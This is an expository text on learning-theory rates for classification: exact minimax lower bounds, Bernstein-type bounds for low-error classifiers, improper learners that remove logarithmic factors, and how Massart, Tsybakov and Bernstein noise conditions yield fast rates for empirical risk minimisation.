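*Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (Kontorovich and Pinelis, 2016) calculates the best possible excess risk exactly. If the two coins are equally likely in advance, the best guess is the coin that makes the observed sample more probable, which means predicting the majority label. The paper breaks ties by following the first label. By symmetry, the majority vote has the same error probability on both coins, so any learner that did better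 on one would do worse on the other. The limiting minimax rate for this class is therefore 0.17/√n, including the constant.

For the same coins, the majority is wrong 5% of the time when ε√n = 1.645, which gives ε = 0.0164 at n = 10,000. So no learner can guarantee an excess risk below about 1.6 percentage points with 95% confidence for every distribution, even when the class has only two members. The Hoeffding argument gave 3.7 points for 1,000 classifiers, and at least 1.6 of those are unavoidable.

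### From one coin to V coins

A class of VC dimension V can label some set of V points in every possible way. Suppose each of these points has probability 1/V, and a separate coin with bias ε towards 0 or 1 decides its label. Choosing the direction of the bias at each point gives 2^V distributions, and the class contains g* for each of them.

Now choose the direction of every coin at random. The labels at the other points then carry no information about the coin at a given point, so the learner faces V separate two-coin problems. If N_j training examples fall on point j, the learner is wrong there with probability at least (1 − ε√N_j)/2. Because √N_j averages at most √(n/V), the expected excess risk, averaged over all the distributions, is at least

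(ε/2)(1 − ε√(n/V)).

Setting ε = ½√(V/n), which requires n ≥ V/4, shows that at least one distribution has an expected excess risk of at least ⅛√(V/n). *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* (Audibert, 2009) obtains the same constant from a general version of this argument.

Lower bounds of order √(V/n) are older. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, prove one with Hellinger distances and credit earlier ones to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and Simon in 1993. Massart and Nédélec restate the 1995 result with an explicit constant, e^(−8)/(2√6) · √((V−1)/n). For V = 9 and n = 10,000, this is only 0.0002 percentage points, compared with 0.375 for Audibert's bound.

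Kontorovich and Pinelis raise the constant in the lower bound to its best value. As n/V grows, the minimax expected excess risk for the class of all labelings of V points approaches 0.17√(V/n), and ERM attains it. With nine points and n = 10,000, this is 0.51 percentage points, while the maximal inequality gives 1.8 points for the 512 classifiers in the class. The Hoeffding argument therefore overstates the worst-case expected excess risk by a factor of about 3.5. Other classes with the same V may be harder to learn, and Kontorovich and Pinelis think current methods cannot give an exact constant for the hardest of them.

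Kontorovich and Pinelis also show that the average excess risk is not due to just a few very bad samples. If n is at least 12.8V, then for every learner there is a distribution on which its excess risk exceeds √(V/(320n)) with probability at least 23.8%. For V = 9 and n = 10,000, that threshold is 0.17 percentage points.

The best classifier in this construction errs almost half the time, but the slow rate also occurs with less noisy labels. Devroye and Lugosi show this by fixing the best risk in the class at a chosen value. They put coins at V − 1 of the points and make the label at the remaining point always 0. For a best risk of 10%, the coin points together get about 20% of the probability. With V = 9 and n = 10,000, each of the eight coins receives about 250 examples, and the worst expected excess risk is about 0.2 × 0.17/√250, or 0.2 percentage points. In general, this risk is of order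 √(L(g°)·V/n), so the rate is still 1/√n for any fixed positive L(g°). Mathiasen and colleagues match this order for every value of L(g°), up to constants and an added term of order V/n.

### The worst distribution changes with n

Devroye and Lugosi note that the bad distributions in their bounds vary with n. For the two coins, the worst ε is about 0.75/√n, so the worst-case coin changes as n grows. The formula above gives the following expected excess risk for ERM.

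| n | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | Worst ε | Excess risk at the worst ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.0046 | 0.0005 | 0.075 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | below 10^(−24) | 0.0016 | 0.00046 | 0.0075 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000,000 | below 10^(−2,000) | below 10^(−24) | 0.00016 | 0.00075 | 0.00017 |

The last column shows what Bousquet and colleagues call the upper envelope of the learning curves, and only this envelope falls as slowly as 1/√n.

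Massart and Nédélec attribute the lower bound to the same cause. The worst distributions are those for which η can be arbitrarily close to 1/2. A fast rate that holds uniformly requires an assumption that excludes values of η near 1/2 or makes them rare.

Such an assumption doesn't help if the proof stays the same. In the first example with 999 flips, every label is certain, so no label is near a coin flip, but the maximum M still averages 1.6 points.

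A variance-based inequality does not help without the assumption either. In the two-coin problem the two classifiers disagree on every example, so the difference between their errors is always 1 or −1. The variance of this difference is 1 − ε², which approaches 1 as ε shrinks, so an inequality that uses the variance does no better than one that uses the range.

Bartlett and colleagues identify the property that makes fast rates provable. For any classifier near the best one, the variance of the difference between their losses must be at most a constant times the excess risk. For the two coins, the ratio of variance to excess risk is about 1/ε. At the worst ε this is 133 for n = 10,000 and 1,330 for n = 1,000,000, so no single constant works for every coin. If we allow only coins with ε of at least 0.1, the ratio is at most 10.

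## What does Bernstein's inequality gain when the best classifier makes few errors?

Bernstein's inequality includes the variance, which Hoeffding's proof drops, so it gives tighter bounds for classifiers that rarely err. If the best classifier in the class rarely errs, the bound on the excess risk of ERM is also smaller, and if it never errs, the bound is of order 1/n.

### The step that keeps the variance

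Let Z₁, …, Z_n be independent draws of a variable Z in [0, 1] with mean μ and variance σ², and let Z̄ be their average. Bernstein's inequality states that for every t > 0

P(Z̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2σ² + 2t/3)),

and the same limit holds for deviations below the mean.

The proof begins like Hoeffding's, with Markov's inequality applied to an exponential, and again needs a bound on E[e^(u(Z−μ))]. Hoeffding's lemma gives e^(u²/8), whatever the variance. Bernstein's proof expands the exponential as a power series instead:

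E[e^(u(Z−μ))] = 1 + u·E[Z − μ] + (u²/2)·E[(Z − μ)²] + (u³/6)·E[(Z − μ)³] + …

The linear term is zero. Since Z − μ lies between −1 and 1, every later expectation is at most σ², so we can take σ² out as a common factor. For 0 < u < 3 the remaining series sums to at most u²/(2(1 − u/3)), which gives

E[e^(u(Z−μ))] ≤ exp(σ²u² / (2(1 − u/3))).

Choosing u = t/(σ² + t/3) gives Bernstein's inequality. For small u the exponent is about σ²u²/2, which equals Hoeffding's u²/8 when σ² = 1/4 and is smaller when σ² < 1/4.

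The term 2t/3 in the denominator comes from the higher powers. When t is much smaller than σ², this term hardly matters, and the bound behaves like the tail of a normal distribution with the correct variance. When t is much larger than σ², the exponent is close to −3nt/2, which is linear in t, so deviations of order 1/n are unlikely.

For a bound at a fixed confidence level, Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, use a version that follows from the closely related inequality of Bennett. With probability at least 1 − δ,

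μ − Z̄ ≤ √(2σ²·log(1/δ)/n) + log(1/δ)/(3n).

The following table compares the inequalities for one fixed classifier at n = 10,000.

| Limit | Risk 0.5 | Risk 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that training error exceeds risk by 1 point or more, Hoeffding | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| The same probability, Bernstein | 0.139 | 4 · 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Amount by which risk exceeds training error, 95% confidence, Hoeffding | 0.0122 | 0.0122 |
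| The same amount, Bernstein | 0.0123 | 0.0025 |

At a risk of 50%, Bernstein's inequality is slightly worse than Hoeffding's, because the variance is at its maximum and Bernstein's bound has an extra term. At a risk of 1%, Bernstein's bound is about five times tighter.

A classifier g has a loss of 0 or 1 on each example, so the variance of its loss is L(g)(1 − L(g)), which is at most L(g). Low risk therefore implies low variance, and we can replace the unknown σ² in Bernstein's inequality with L(g), the risk we are trying to bound.

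### When some classifier never errs

In the realisable case g° has zero risk, so it makes no training errors, and neither does the classifier that ERM picks. A classifier with risk ε labels n independent examples correctly with probability

(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−nε).

By the union bound, the probability that any classifier with a risk above ε makes no training errors is at most N·e^(−nε). This is also a limit on the probability that L(ĝ) exceeds ε. Setting it equal to δ shows that L(ĝ) ≤ log(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, which is 0.001 in the running example. For the expected risk, integrate the tail and cap the probability at 1:

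E[L(ĝ)] ≤ ∫₀^∞ min(1, N·e^(−nε)) dε = (log N)/n + 1/n = (1 + log N)/n.

For N = 1,000 and n = 10,000 this is 0.0008, more than twenty times smaller than the 0.0186 from the maximal inequality.

When a classifier's risk ε is small, Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's because its exponent is proportional to ε instead of ε². By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the classifier makes no training errors is at most e^(−2nε²), which is 98% at ε = 0.1% and n = 10,000. The actual probability is about 0.005%. Bernstein's inequality with σ² ≤ ε and t = ε gives e^(−3nε/8), which differs from the directly calculated bound e^(−nε) only by a constant factor in the exponent.

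The corresponding rate for ERM over a class of VC dimension V is (V·log(n/V) + log(1/δ))/n, and Hanneke and Xu note that no proper learner can guarantee a better rate for every class. With V = 9 and n = 10,000, V·log(n/V)/n is 0.63%, while V/n is 0.09%.

A small example shows how a proper learner, which must choose a classifier from the class, can incur the extra logarithmic factor in its risk. Take 2,001 points and a class in which each classifier answers 0 at one point and 1 at all the others, so V = 1. The distribution excludes one point, spreads its probability evenly over the other 2,000, and gives every example the label 1. The only classifier in the class with zero risk is the one that answers 0 at the excluded point. After 10,000 draws, about 13 of the other 2,000 points have not appeared. A proper learner can't distinguish them from the excluded point, so it chooses wrongly about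 93% of the time and then has a risk of 1/2,000, which is five times 1/n. A learner that could use classifiers outside the class would answer 1 everywhere and have zero risk.

In 2016 Hanneke found an improper learner whose error bound has no logarithm, and simpler ones followed. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, analyse one of the simplest, which splits the sample into three equal blocks, fits a classifier with no training errors to each, and takes a majority vote. They proved that this rule reaches the optimal rate (V + log(1/δ))/n up to constants, which settled a conjecture from 2024. In the example with 2,001 points, each of the three classifiers predicts 0 at only one point, so the majority errs only if at least two choose the same ordinary point. If the learner breaks ties at random, that happens in about 0.15% of samples.

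### When the best classifier errs sometimes

For deviations below the mean, the term 2t/3 drops out. The reason is that e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for every x ≥ 0, so the proof needs no higher powers. After a union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in a finite class satisfies

L(g) ≤ L_n(g) + √(2·L(g)·log(N/δ)/n).

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a version for infinite classes in 1974. It is a relative-deviation bound, because it limits the gap between risk and training error in proportion to the square root of the risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, every g in the class satisfies

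L(g) − L_n(g) ≤ 2·√(L(g)·(log S(2n) + log(4/δ))/n),

where S is the growth function. The proof uses the ghost sample and the random swaps again. Swapping an example with its ghost partner changes the difference between the two error counts only if g errs on exactly one of them. The number of such pairs is at most the total number of errors in both samples, so a classifier with few errors has a difference that varies little. Hanneke and Xu improved this type of bound by a logarithmic factor in 2025, using chaining and the variances of loss differences.

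In both bounds the unknown L(g) appears on both sides. They have the form A ≤ B√A + C, which is a quadratic inequality in √A. Solving it gives √A ≤ (B + √(B² + 4C))/2, which is at most B + √C, and substituting this into the original inequality gives

A ≤ C + B√C + B².

Apply this to ĝ, with A = L(ĝ), C = L_n(ĝ) and B = √(2·log(N/δ)/n). As before, L_n(ĝ) ≤ L_n(g°), and g° needs no union bound. By Bernstein's inequality, L_n(g°) exceeds L(g°) by little more than √(2·L(g°)·log(1/δ)/n). Up to constants, the excess risk is therefore at most

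√(L(g°)·log(N/δ)/n) + log(N/δ)/n,

and for a class of VC dimension V it is of order

√(L(g°)·V·log n/n) + V·log n/n.

In the running example log(N/δ) is 9.9, so the leading term √(2·L(g°)·log(N/δ)/n) is 0.0045 if the best classifier has a 1% error rate and 0.022 if it has a 25% error rate. The table gives this term and the complete 95% bound on excess risk. The complete bound comes from solving the quadratic exactly, with a failure probability of δ/2 each for ĝ and g°.

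| Risk of the best classifier | Leading term, n = 10,000 | Full bound, n = 10,000 | Full bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0021 | 0.00002 |
| 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.0043 | 0.00025 |
| 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.0092 | 0.00075 |
| 0.25 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.0035 |

At the smaller sample size, the corresponding Hoeffding bound is 0.037 for any L(g°). The Bernstein bound is four times tighter when the best risk is 1%, but no tighter when it is 25%.

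With 100 times more data, the bound shrinks by a factor of 100 only in the first row. In the last row it shrinks by a factor of about 10, which is the slow rate. For any fixed positive L(g°), the square-root term dominates once n is well above log(N/δ)/L(g°), which is about 1,000 examples for a best risk of 1%. A low L(g°) therefore reduces the constant in front of 1/√n, but it improves the rate only if L(g°) is itself of order 1/n.

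Devroye and Lugosi proved a lower bound of √(L(g°)·V/n), so no proof can remove this term if L(g°) is all we know about the distribution. Knowing more can give a faster rate. In an example from Massart and Nédélec, labels agree with g* 75% of the time at every point. The Bayes risk is 25%, but ERM still has a rate close to V/n because no point has label probabilities near 50%, a condition called Massart noise.

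### Proper learners lose a factor √log(1/τ)

The upper and lower bounds still differ by a logarithm. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, investigated whether it comes from the proof or from ERM. "Agnostic" means that the theory doesn't assume a perfect classifier in the class. Write τ for L(g°). From a result that Li, Long and Srinivasan proved in 2001, they derive a bound for ERM in which log(1/τ) replaces log n under the root:

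L(ĝ) ≤ τ + c·(√(τ·(V·log(1/τ) + log(1/δ))/n) + (V·log(n/V) + log(1/δ))/n).

The lower bound for all learners has the same form without log(1/τ) and log(n/V). The leading terms therefore differ by a factor of √log(1/τ), which is 1.2 at τ = 25%, 2.1 at 1% and 3.0 at 0.01%. At constant τ this factor does not change the rate, which is why ERM is optimal, up to constants, in the usual worst-case analysis.

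Hanneke and colleagues proved that every proper learner loses this factor on some problem when τ is between a constant times V·log(n/V)/n and a small constant. Their construction is a noisier version of the example with the missing point. There are about V/τ points, every label is 1, and each classifier in the class predicts 0 at exactly V points. The distribution makes V points, unknown to the learner, slightly less likely than the rest, so the best classifier predicts 0 at those points. The learner does best by predicting 0 at the V points that appear least often in the sample.

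This fails, for example, when V = 9, there are 630 points, and each secret point has a probability 30% below 1/630. The best classifier then has a risk of 1%. In 10,000 examples, an ordinary point appears about 16 times on average and a secret point about 11 times. But about six of the 621 ordinary points appear seven times or fewer by chance, compared with only about one of the nine secret points. The nine points seen least often therefore include only one or two secret points, and the learner's excess risk is about 0.37 percentage points.

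The logarithm appears because there are many ordinary points, and the lowest of their random counts falls further below the average than a typical one. The labels in the example have no noise, but the best classifier still errs because the class excludes the rule that predicts 1 everywhere.

### Training pairs of classifiers that disagree

Hanneke and colleagues also found an improper algorithm, DisagreeingExperts, that avoids the loss for most values of τ. It relies on an observation about near-optimal classifiers, the ones ERM might plausibly return.

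If every two of these classifiers disagree on at most a fraction of about τ/log(1/τ) of the examples, their errors are strongly correlated, and the differences between their training errors have a small variance. ERM then has an excess risk of order √(τV/n) without modification.

Otherwise, two near-optimal classifiers g₁ and g₂ disagree more often than that. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so

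L(g₁) + L(g₂) = P(they disagree) + 2·P(both are wrong).

If two classifiers each have a risk of about 1% and disagree on 0.4% of examples, both are wrong on only about 0.8%. The examples on which they agree are therefore an easier problem, with a best risk of about 0.8% instead of 1%.

The algorithm repeats this step on the examples where all earlier pairs agree. Each round multiplies the best risk there by about 1 − 1/log(1/τ). After on the order of log(1/τ)·log log(1/τ) rounds, the best risk is down to τ/log(1/τ), which cancels the extra logarithm in the bound for ERM. The algorithm then runs ERM on the examples where all the pairs agree.

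The examples where some pair disagrees have a total probability of at most 8τ, and the algorithm runs ERM separately on them. The excess risk within this group can be as large as √(V/(τn)), but multiplying by the group's probability reduces its contribution to order √(τV/n). To label a new object, the final classifier checks whether any pair disagrees about it and uses the classifier for the matching group. This combined classifier is usually not in the class, so the lower bound for proper learners does not apply.

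The guarantee for the whole procedure is

τ + c·(√(τ·(V + log(1/δ))/n) + log⁵(n/V)·(V + log(1/δ))/n).

The fifth power arises because the algorithm has to divide its examples among the rounds, and because a pair that disagrees makes the remaining problem easier only if τ is large compared with the estimation error. For smaller τ, the analysis relies on plain ERM, which the procedure also trains and compares on held-out data. With V = 9, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 20 before any constant, so the bound guarantees nothing. That term falls below 1% only at around 4 billion examples. The algorithm also needs δ as an input, and Hanneke and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a near-optimal pair that disagrees.

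### Best risks of order V/n

This left open what happens when τ is about V/n, between the realisable case and ordinary noise. Hanneke and colleagues suggested the lower bound might be higher there.

Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, showed that it is not. Their learner combines many ERM classifiers, runs efficiently, and has no logarithms in its error terms, but its bound multiplies τ by a factor of up to 2.1. If τ is about V/n, the extra 1.1τ is of no larger order than the V/n term that no learner can avoid. If τ is 10%, the guarantee allows a risk of 21% however large n is.

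Mathiasen and colleagues reduced the factor to 1 in August 2026, so their bound matches the lower bound at every τ. The bounds on risk compare as follows, omitting the terms in δ and all other constants.

| Learner | Bound on risk |
|---|---|
| ERM | τ + √(τV·log(1/τ)/n) + V·log(n/V)/n |
| Hanneke and colleagues | τ + √(τV/n) + V·log⁵(n/V)/n |
| Asilis and colleagues | 2.1τ + √(τV/n) + V/n |
| Mathiasen and colleagues | τ + √(τV/n) + V/n |

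The 2026 learner starts from a leave-one-out problem, predicting one hidden label from all the other labels in a sample. The hidden label can complete the sample in two ways, and a prediction rule chooses between them for every possible set of other labels. Mathiasen and colleagues proved that some rule makes at most k + 120√(Vk) + 7,202V mistakes when each of the n labels is hidden in turn, where k is the fewest errors any classifier in the class makes on the sample. The bound for an older rule by Philip Long multiplied k by a factor larger than 1, which would have carried over to τ.

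To get a bound that also holds with high probability, the algorithm trains the rule on many successively longer parts of the data and averages the predictions. It then uses fresh examples to choose the threshold that turns the average into a 0 or a 1. It needs neither τ nor δ as input.

### Measuring the variance

Bernstein's inequality contains the true variance, which the learner doesn't know. Maurer and Pontil replace it with the sample variance s², computed from the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

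μ − Z̄ ≤ √(2s²·log(2/δ)/n) + 7·log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

This is an empirical Bernstein bound. Its proof shows that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation s by more than √(2·log(1/δ)/(n − 1)) with probability at most δ. Substituting this limit on the standard deviation into Bennett's inequality raises the constant in the last term from 1/3 to 7/3, and a union bound over the two failure events replaces log(1/δ) with log(2/δ).

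For a finite class, log(2N/δ) replaces log(2/δ). In the running example, the empirical Bernstein bound then shows that a classifier with a training error of 1% has a risk at most 0.7 percentage points above that error, compared with 2.2 points under Hoeffding's inequality. For a classifier with a training error of 50%, the empirical Bernstein bound is 2.5 points, slightly worse than Hoeffding's.

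Maurer and Pontil turn the bound into a learning method, sample-variance penalisation, which chooses the classifier that minimises

L_n(g) + λ·s(g)/√n,

where s(g) is the sample standard deviation of its loss and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ERM. For a suitable λ, they bound the excess risk by a term proportional to √(σ²(g°)/n), where σ²(g°) is the variance of the best member's loss, plus a term of order 1/n up to logarithms. If the best member's loss has zero variance, only the fast term remains, even if its risk is high.

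In their example, one choice always has a loss of exactly 1/2, and the other has a loss of 0 or 1 with mean 1/2 + ε. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.005, ERM picks the worse choice whenever its average loss falls below 1/2, which happens about 16% of the time. Sample-variance penalisation with λ = 2.5 adds 0.0125 to the score of the variable choice and cuts that probability to about 0.02%. The worst-case excess risk over all ε is of order 1/√n for ERM and 1/n for sample-variance penalisation.

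The advantage reverses if the variable choice is the better one. If its mean loss is 0.495 instead of 0.505, the method with the same penalty chooses the constant loss about 93% of the time. Maurer and Pontil acknowledge that their method does worse than ERM when better choices have larger variances, but they consider this unnatural. In their simulation with 500 choices and up to 500 examples, penalisation had a consistently lower excess risk than ERM, though the difference was small compared with the best risk of about 25%.

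Sample-variance penalisation changes almost nothing in ordinary classification. The variance of a 0-1 loss depends only on the error rate and rises with it up to 50%, so at realistic sample sizes the classifier with the fewest training errors also has the lowest penalised score. The method can differ from empirical risk minimisation (ERM) only when the loss takes values other than 0 and 1, such as a fixed value for declining to answer.

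## When does low excess risk force low variance, and what rate follows?

*Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) points out that when labels are noisy, a small excess risk doesn't always imply a small loss variance. But ERM only compares classifiers on the same examples, so we can apply Bernstein's inequality to the difference between their losses. Under certain noise conditions, the variance of that difference shrinks with the excess risk.

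### The variance of a loss difference

For a classifier g in the class, let

D_g = 1{g(X) ≠ Y} − 1{g°(X) ≠ Y}.

Its expectation is the excess risk, which we write as r(g) = L(g) − L(g°). D_g is 0 where g and g° agree, and 1 or −1 where they disagree. Its square is therefore 1 exactly where they disagree, and

Var(D_g) = P(g(X) ≠ g°(X)) − r(g)² ≤ P(g(X) ≠ g°(X)).

Write d(g) for the probability of disagreement on the right.

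ERM can prefer g to g° only if the sample average of D_g is zero or negative, which means that it falls at least r(g) below its expectation. D_g ranges over an interval of length 2, so the last term in the denominator of Bernstein's inequality is 4t/3 instead of 2t/3:

P(the average of D_g is at least t below r(g)) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2d(g) + 4t/3)).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ/N, so that a union bound covers the whole class, and write λ = log(N/δ)/n. Then t² = 2d(g)λ + (4λ/3)t, and the positive solution of this equation is at most √(2d(g)λ) + 4λ/3. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

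r(ĝ) ≤ √(2·d(ĝ)·λ) + 4λ/3.

In the running example λ is 0.00099. If we know only that d(ĝ) ≤ 1, the bound is 0.046, the same as Hoeffding's, so taking the difference does not improve the bound by itself, just as in the two-coin problem. To get a faster rate, we need an assumption that makes d(g) small whenever r(g) is small.

From here on, assume that g* is in the class, so that g° = g*. The identity for the gap to g* then applies directly:

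r(g) = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{g(X) ≠ g*(X)} ].

Gains and losses can no longer cancel, so a classifier can disagree often and still lose little only where the two labels are almost equally likely.

### Massart noise

Massart noise with margin gap h rules such points out altogether. It requires |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h at every x, so each disagreement costs at least h. Therefore r(g) ≥ h·d(g), and

Var(D_g) ≤ d(g) ≤ r(g)/h.

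With h = 0.5, the more probable label at every point has probability at least 75%, so a classifier with an excess risk of 1 point disagrees with g* on at most 2% of cases. On 10,000 examples, the average of D_g then has a standard deviation of at most 0.14 points, and ERM would select this classifier over g* only if the average deviated from its mean by at least seven standard deviations. For an excess risk of 0.1 points, the standard deviation is at most 0.045 points, and a deviation of about two standard deviations could be enough. Without the noise condition, the standard deviation could be as large as 1 point in both cases.

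Substituting d(ĝ) ≤ r(ĝ)/h into the bound gives an inequality with r = r(ĝ) on both sides:

r ≤ √(2rλ/h) + 4λ/3.

This is a quadratic inequality in √r, and its solution is

r ≤ λ · (√(1/(2h)) + √(1/(2h) + 4/3))².

For h = 0.5 the factor after λ is 6.4, so the excess risk is at most 0.0063 with 95% confidence, compared with 0.046 from Hoeffding's inequality. Reaching 0.0063 with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 530,000 examples. Without the term 4λ/3, the bound would be 4λ, or 0.0040.

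The gain depends on h, as the next table shows for the same class and confidence level.

| Margin gap h | Values of η that the condition excludes | Bound, n = 10,000 | Bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | strictly between 0 and 1 | 0.0042 | 0.000042 |
| 0.5 | strictly between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.0063 | 0.000063 |
| 0.1 | strictly between 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.022 | 0.00022 |
| 0.05 | strictly between 0.475 and 0.525 | 0.042 | 0.00042 |
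| none assumed | none | 0.046 | 0.0045 |

At n = 10,000, the assumption stops helping once h falls below about 0.046. The variance bound r/h is then greater than 1 at the relevant excess risks, and the variance is at most 1 even without the assumption.

If the label differs from g*(x) with the same probability, (1 − h)/2, at every x, then d(g) = r(g)/h exactly. The bound d(g) ≤ r(g)/h is therefore the best possible for a given h.

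### Tsybakov noise

Massart's condition excludes many ordinary problems. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of logistic regression, where η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for a score s that is linear in the features. A margin gap of 0.5 would require every score to lie outside the interval from −1.1 to 1.1. Any positive margin gap requires some interval around zero to contain no scores, but real data usually include ambiguous cases, such as blurry images.

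Tsybakov noise allows them if they are rare. It requires that, for some C and q > 0,

P(|2η(X) − 1| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^q for every t > 0.

A larger margin exponent q means fewer points whose label is nearly a coin flip. In logistic regression, if the score has a bounded density near zero, the probability that |2η(X) − 1| ≤ t is at most proportional to t, so q = 1.

Two other conditions are equivalent to this one, with α = q/(1 + q) and constants that may differ:

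- Disagreement form: every classifier g satisfies P(g(X) ≠ g*(X)) ≤ c·(L(g) − L(g*))^α.
- Set form: every set A of inputs satisfies P(X ∈ A) ≤ c·(E[|2η(X) − 1| · 1{X ∈ A}])^α.

The disagreement form and the set form are equivalent, because every set A is the disagreement region of the classifier that reverses g* on A and agrees with it elsewhere. We need the disagreement form to bound a variance.

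Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, derives the disagreement form by splitting the inputs at a threshold t. Ignore all the disagreements at points with |2η(x) − 1| ≤ t. Each of the others costs more than t, and their total probability is at least d(g) − C·t^q, since the ignored points have probability at most C·t^q. Hence

r(g) ≥ t · (d(g) − C·t^q).

This holds for every t > 0, so we can choose the best one. A small t gives each remaining disagreement a low price, and a large t leaves few disagreements to count. Setting the derivative d(g) − C(1 + q)t^q to zero gives

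t = (d(g) / (C(1 + q)))^(1/q).

At this threshold C·t^q is d(g)/(1 + q), so the bracket equals d(g)·q/(1 + q), and

r(g) ≥ (q/(1 + q)) · (C(1 + q))^(−1/q) · d(g)^((1+q)/q).

Solving for d(g) gives the disagreement form with α = q/(1 + q) and c = (1 + q)·q^(−q/(1+q))·C^(1/(1+q)).

For example, suppose |2η(X) − 1| is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that q = 1 and C = 1. For a classifier that disagrees with g* on 10% of cases, the best threshold is 0.05, and the excess risk is at least 0.05 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.0025. The true minimum is 0.005, reached when the classifier disagrees only on the least certain 10% of cases. The bound is half the true minimum but has the correct power of the disagreement probability.

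Conversely, the disagreement form implies Tsybakov noise. Let g differ from g* exactly on the set where |2η(x) − 1| ≤ t, and let p be the probability of that set. The excess risk of g is at most t·p, so the disagreement form gives p ≤ c·(t·p)^α. Solving for p gives p ≤ c^(1/(1−α))·t^(α/(1−α)), which is the Tsybakov condition with q = α/(1 − α).

At α = 1 the same inequality becomes p ≤ c·t·p, so p = 0 whenever t < 1/c. This is Massart noise with h = 1/c, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero.

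### The Bernstein condition

The proof for Massart noise used the noise condition only to bound the variance of D_g. We can therefore assume that bound directly. The Bernstein condition, with variance exponent α between 0 and 1 and constant B ≥ 1, requires that

Var(D_g) ≤ B·r(g)^α for every g in the class.

van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, credit the name to Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson, who showed in 2006 that the condition is sufficient for fast rates with any bounded loss. Some versions limit E[D_g²] instead of the variance, which makes no difference to the rates.

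The condition always holds with α = 0, because the variance of D_g never exceeds 1. Massart noise gives α = 1 and B = 1/h, and Tsybakov noise gives α = q/(1 + q). An exponent above 1 is impossible if the class contains classifiers with arbitrarily small positive excess risk. The probability of disagreement is at least the excess risk, so the variance is at least r(g) − r(g)². For any constant C and any α > 1, this exceeds C·r(g)^α when r(g) is small enough.

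The Bernstein condition has to hold only for classifiers in the class, whereas the disagreement form of the Tsybakov noise condition has to hold for every classifier. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips on 30% of the inputs and certain on the rest, and every classifier in the class predicts 1 on that 30%. The Tsybakov condition fails for every q, because |2η(X) − 1| is zero with probability 0.3. But the classifiers in the class never disagree on those inputs, and elsewhere each disagreement with g° has excess loss 1, so the Bernstein condition holds with α = 1 and B = 1.

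The definition of the margin condition can matter if classifiers disagree at ties, where η is exactly 1/2. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) restricts only the probability that 0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t, which leaves out ties. Its analysis of rules that first estimate η depends only on the excess risk from mistakes, and a mistake at a tie adds none. The variance argument also depends on how often classifiers disagree. A classifier that differs from g* only at ties has zero excess risk, but its loss differs from that of g* by 1 or −1 wherever the two disagree, so no Bernstein condition with α > 0 can hold relative to g*.

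The generalised condition in *Algorithmic Stability I* avoids this problem by allowing each g to be compared with a different best classifier. A classifier that differs from g* only at ties is also a best classifier, so we can compare it with itself, and the difference is zero. The condition comes from Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), but *Algorithmic Stability I* bounds the variance instead of the second moment.

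### Solving for the excess risk

Applying the variance bound repeatedly shows roughly where the rate comes from. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) starts with the excess risk of ERM, which is of order σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss difference between the learned rule and the best one. Treating σ as a constant gives the slow rate, 1/√n.

The Bernstein condition then shows that σ² is at most of order n^(−α/2), so the excess risk is at most of order n^(−1/2−α/4). This smaller bound on the excess risk gives a smaller bound on the variance, and the argument repeats. Write each excess-risk bound as n^(−e). For α = 1, the exponents e are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, and they approach 1. For α = 1/2, they are 1/2, 5/8, 21/32, and they approach 2/3. In general, each step replaces e with 1/2 + αe/2, which equals e only when e = 1/(2 − α).

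One calculation replaces the repeated steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk r of ERM satisfies

r ≤ √(2B·r^α·λ) + 4λ/3,

so r is at most twice the larger of the two terms. Suppose the square root is the larger. Then r ≤ 2√(2Bλ)·r^(α/2), and dividing both sides by r^(α/2) gives

r^(1−α/2) ≤ √(8Bλ), and so r ≤ (8Bλ)^(1/(2−α)).

If 4λ/3 is the larger term, then r ≤ 8λ/3, which is smaller than 8Bλ because B ≥ 1. When 8Bλ is at most 1, raising it to the power 1/(2 − α) cannot make it smaller, since that power is at most 1. When 8Bλ is above 1, the bound on r holds trivially. In all cases, therefore,

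L(ĝ) − L(g°) ≤ (8B·log(N/δ)/n)^(1/(2−α)).

*Fast rate under margin condition*, a set of lecture notes by Yan, splits the exponent of Bernstein's inequality one step earlier, which replaces the 8 with a 4. For Massart noise with h = 0.5 in the running example, the formula gives 0.016 with the 8 and 0.0079 with the 4. Solving the quadratic exactly gave 0.0063, so these simplifications affect only the constant.

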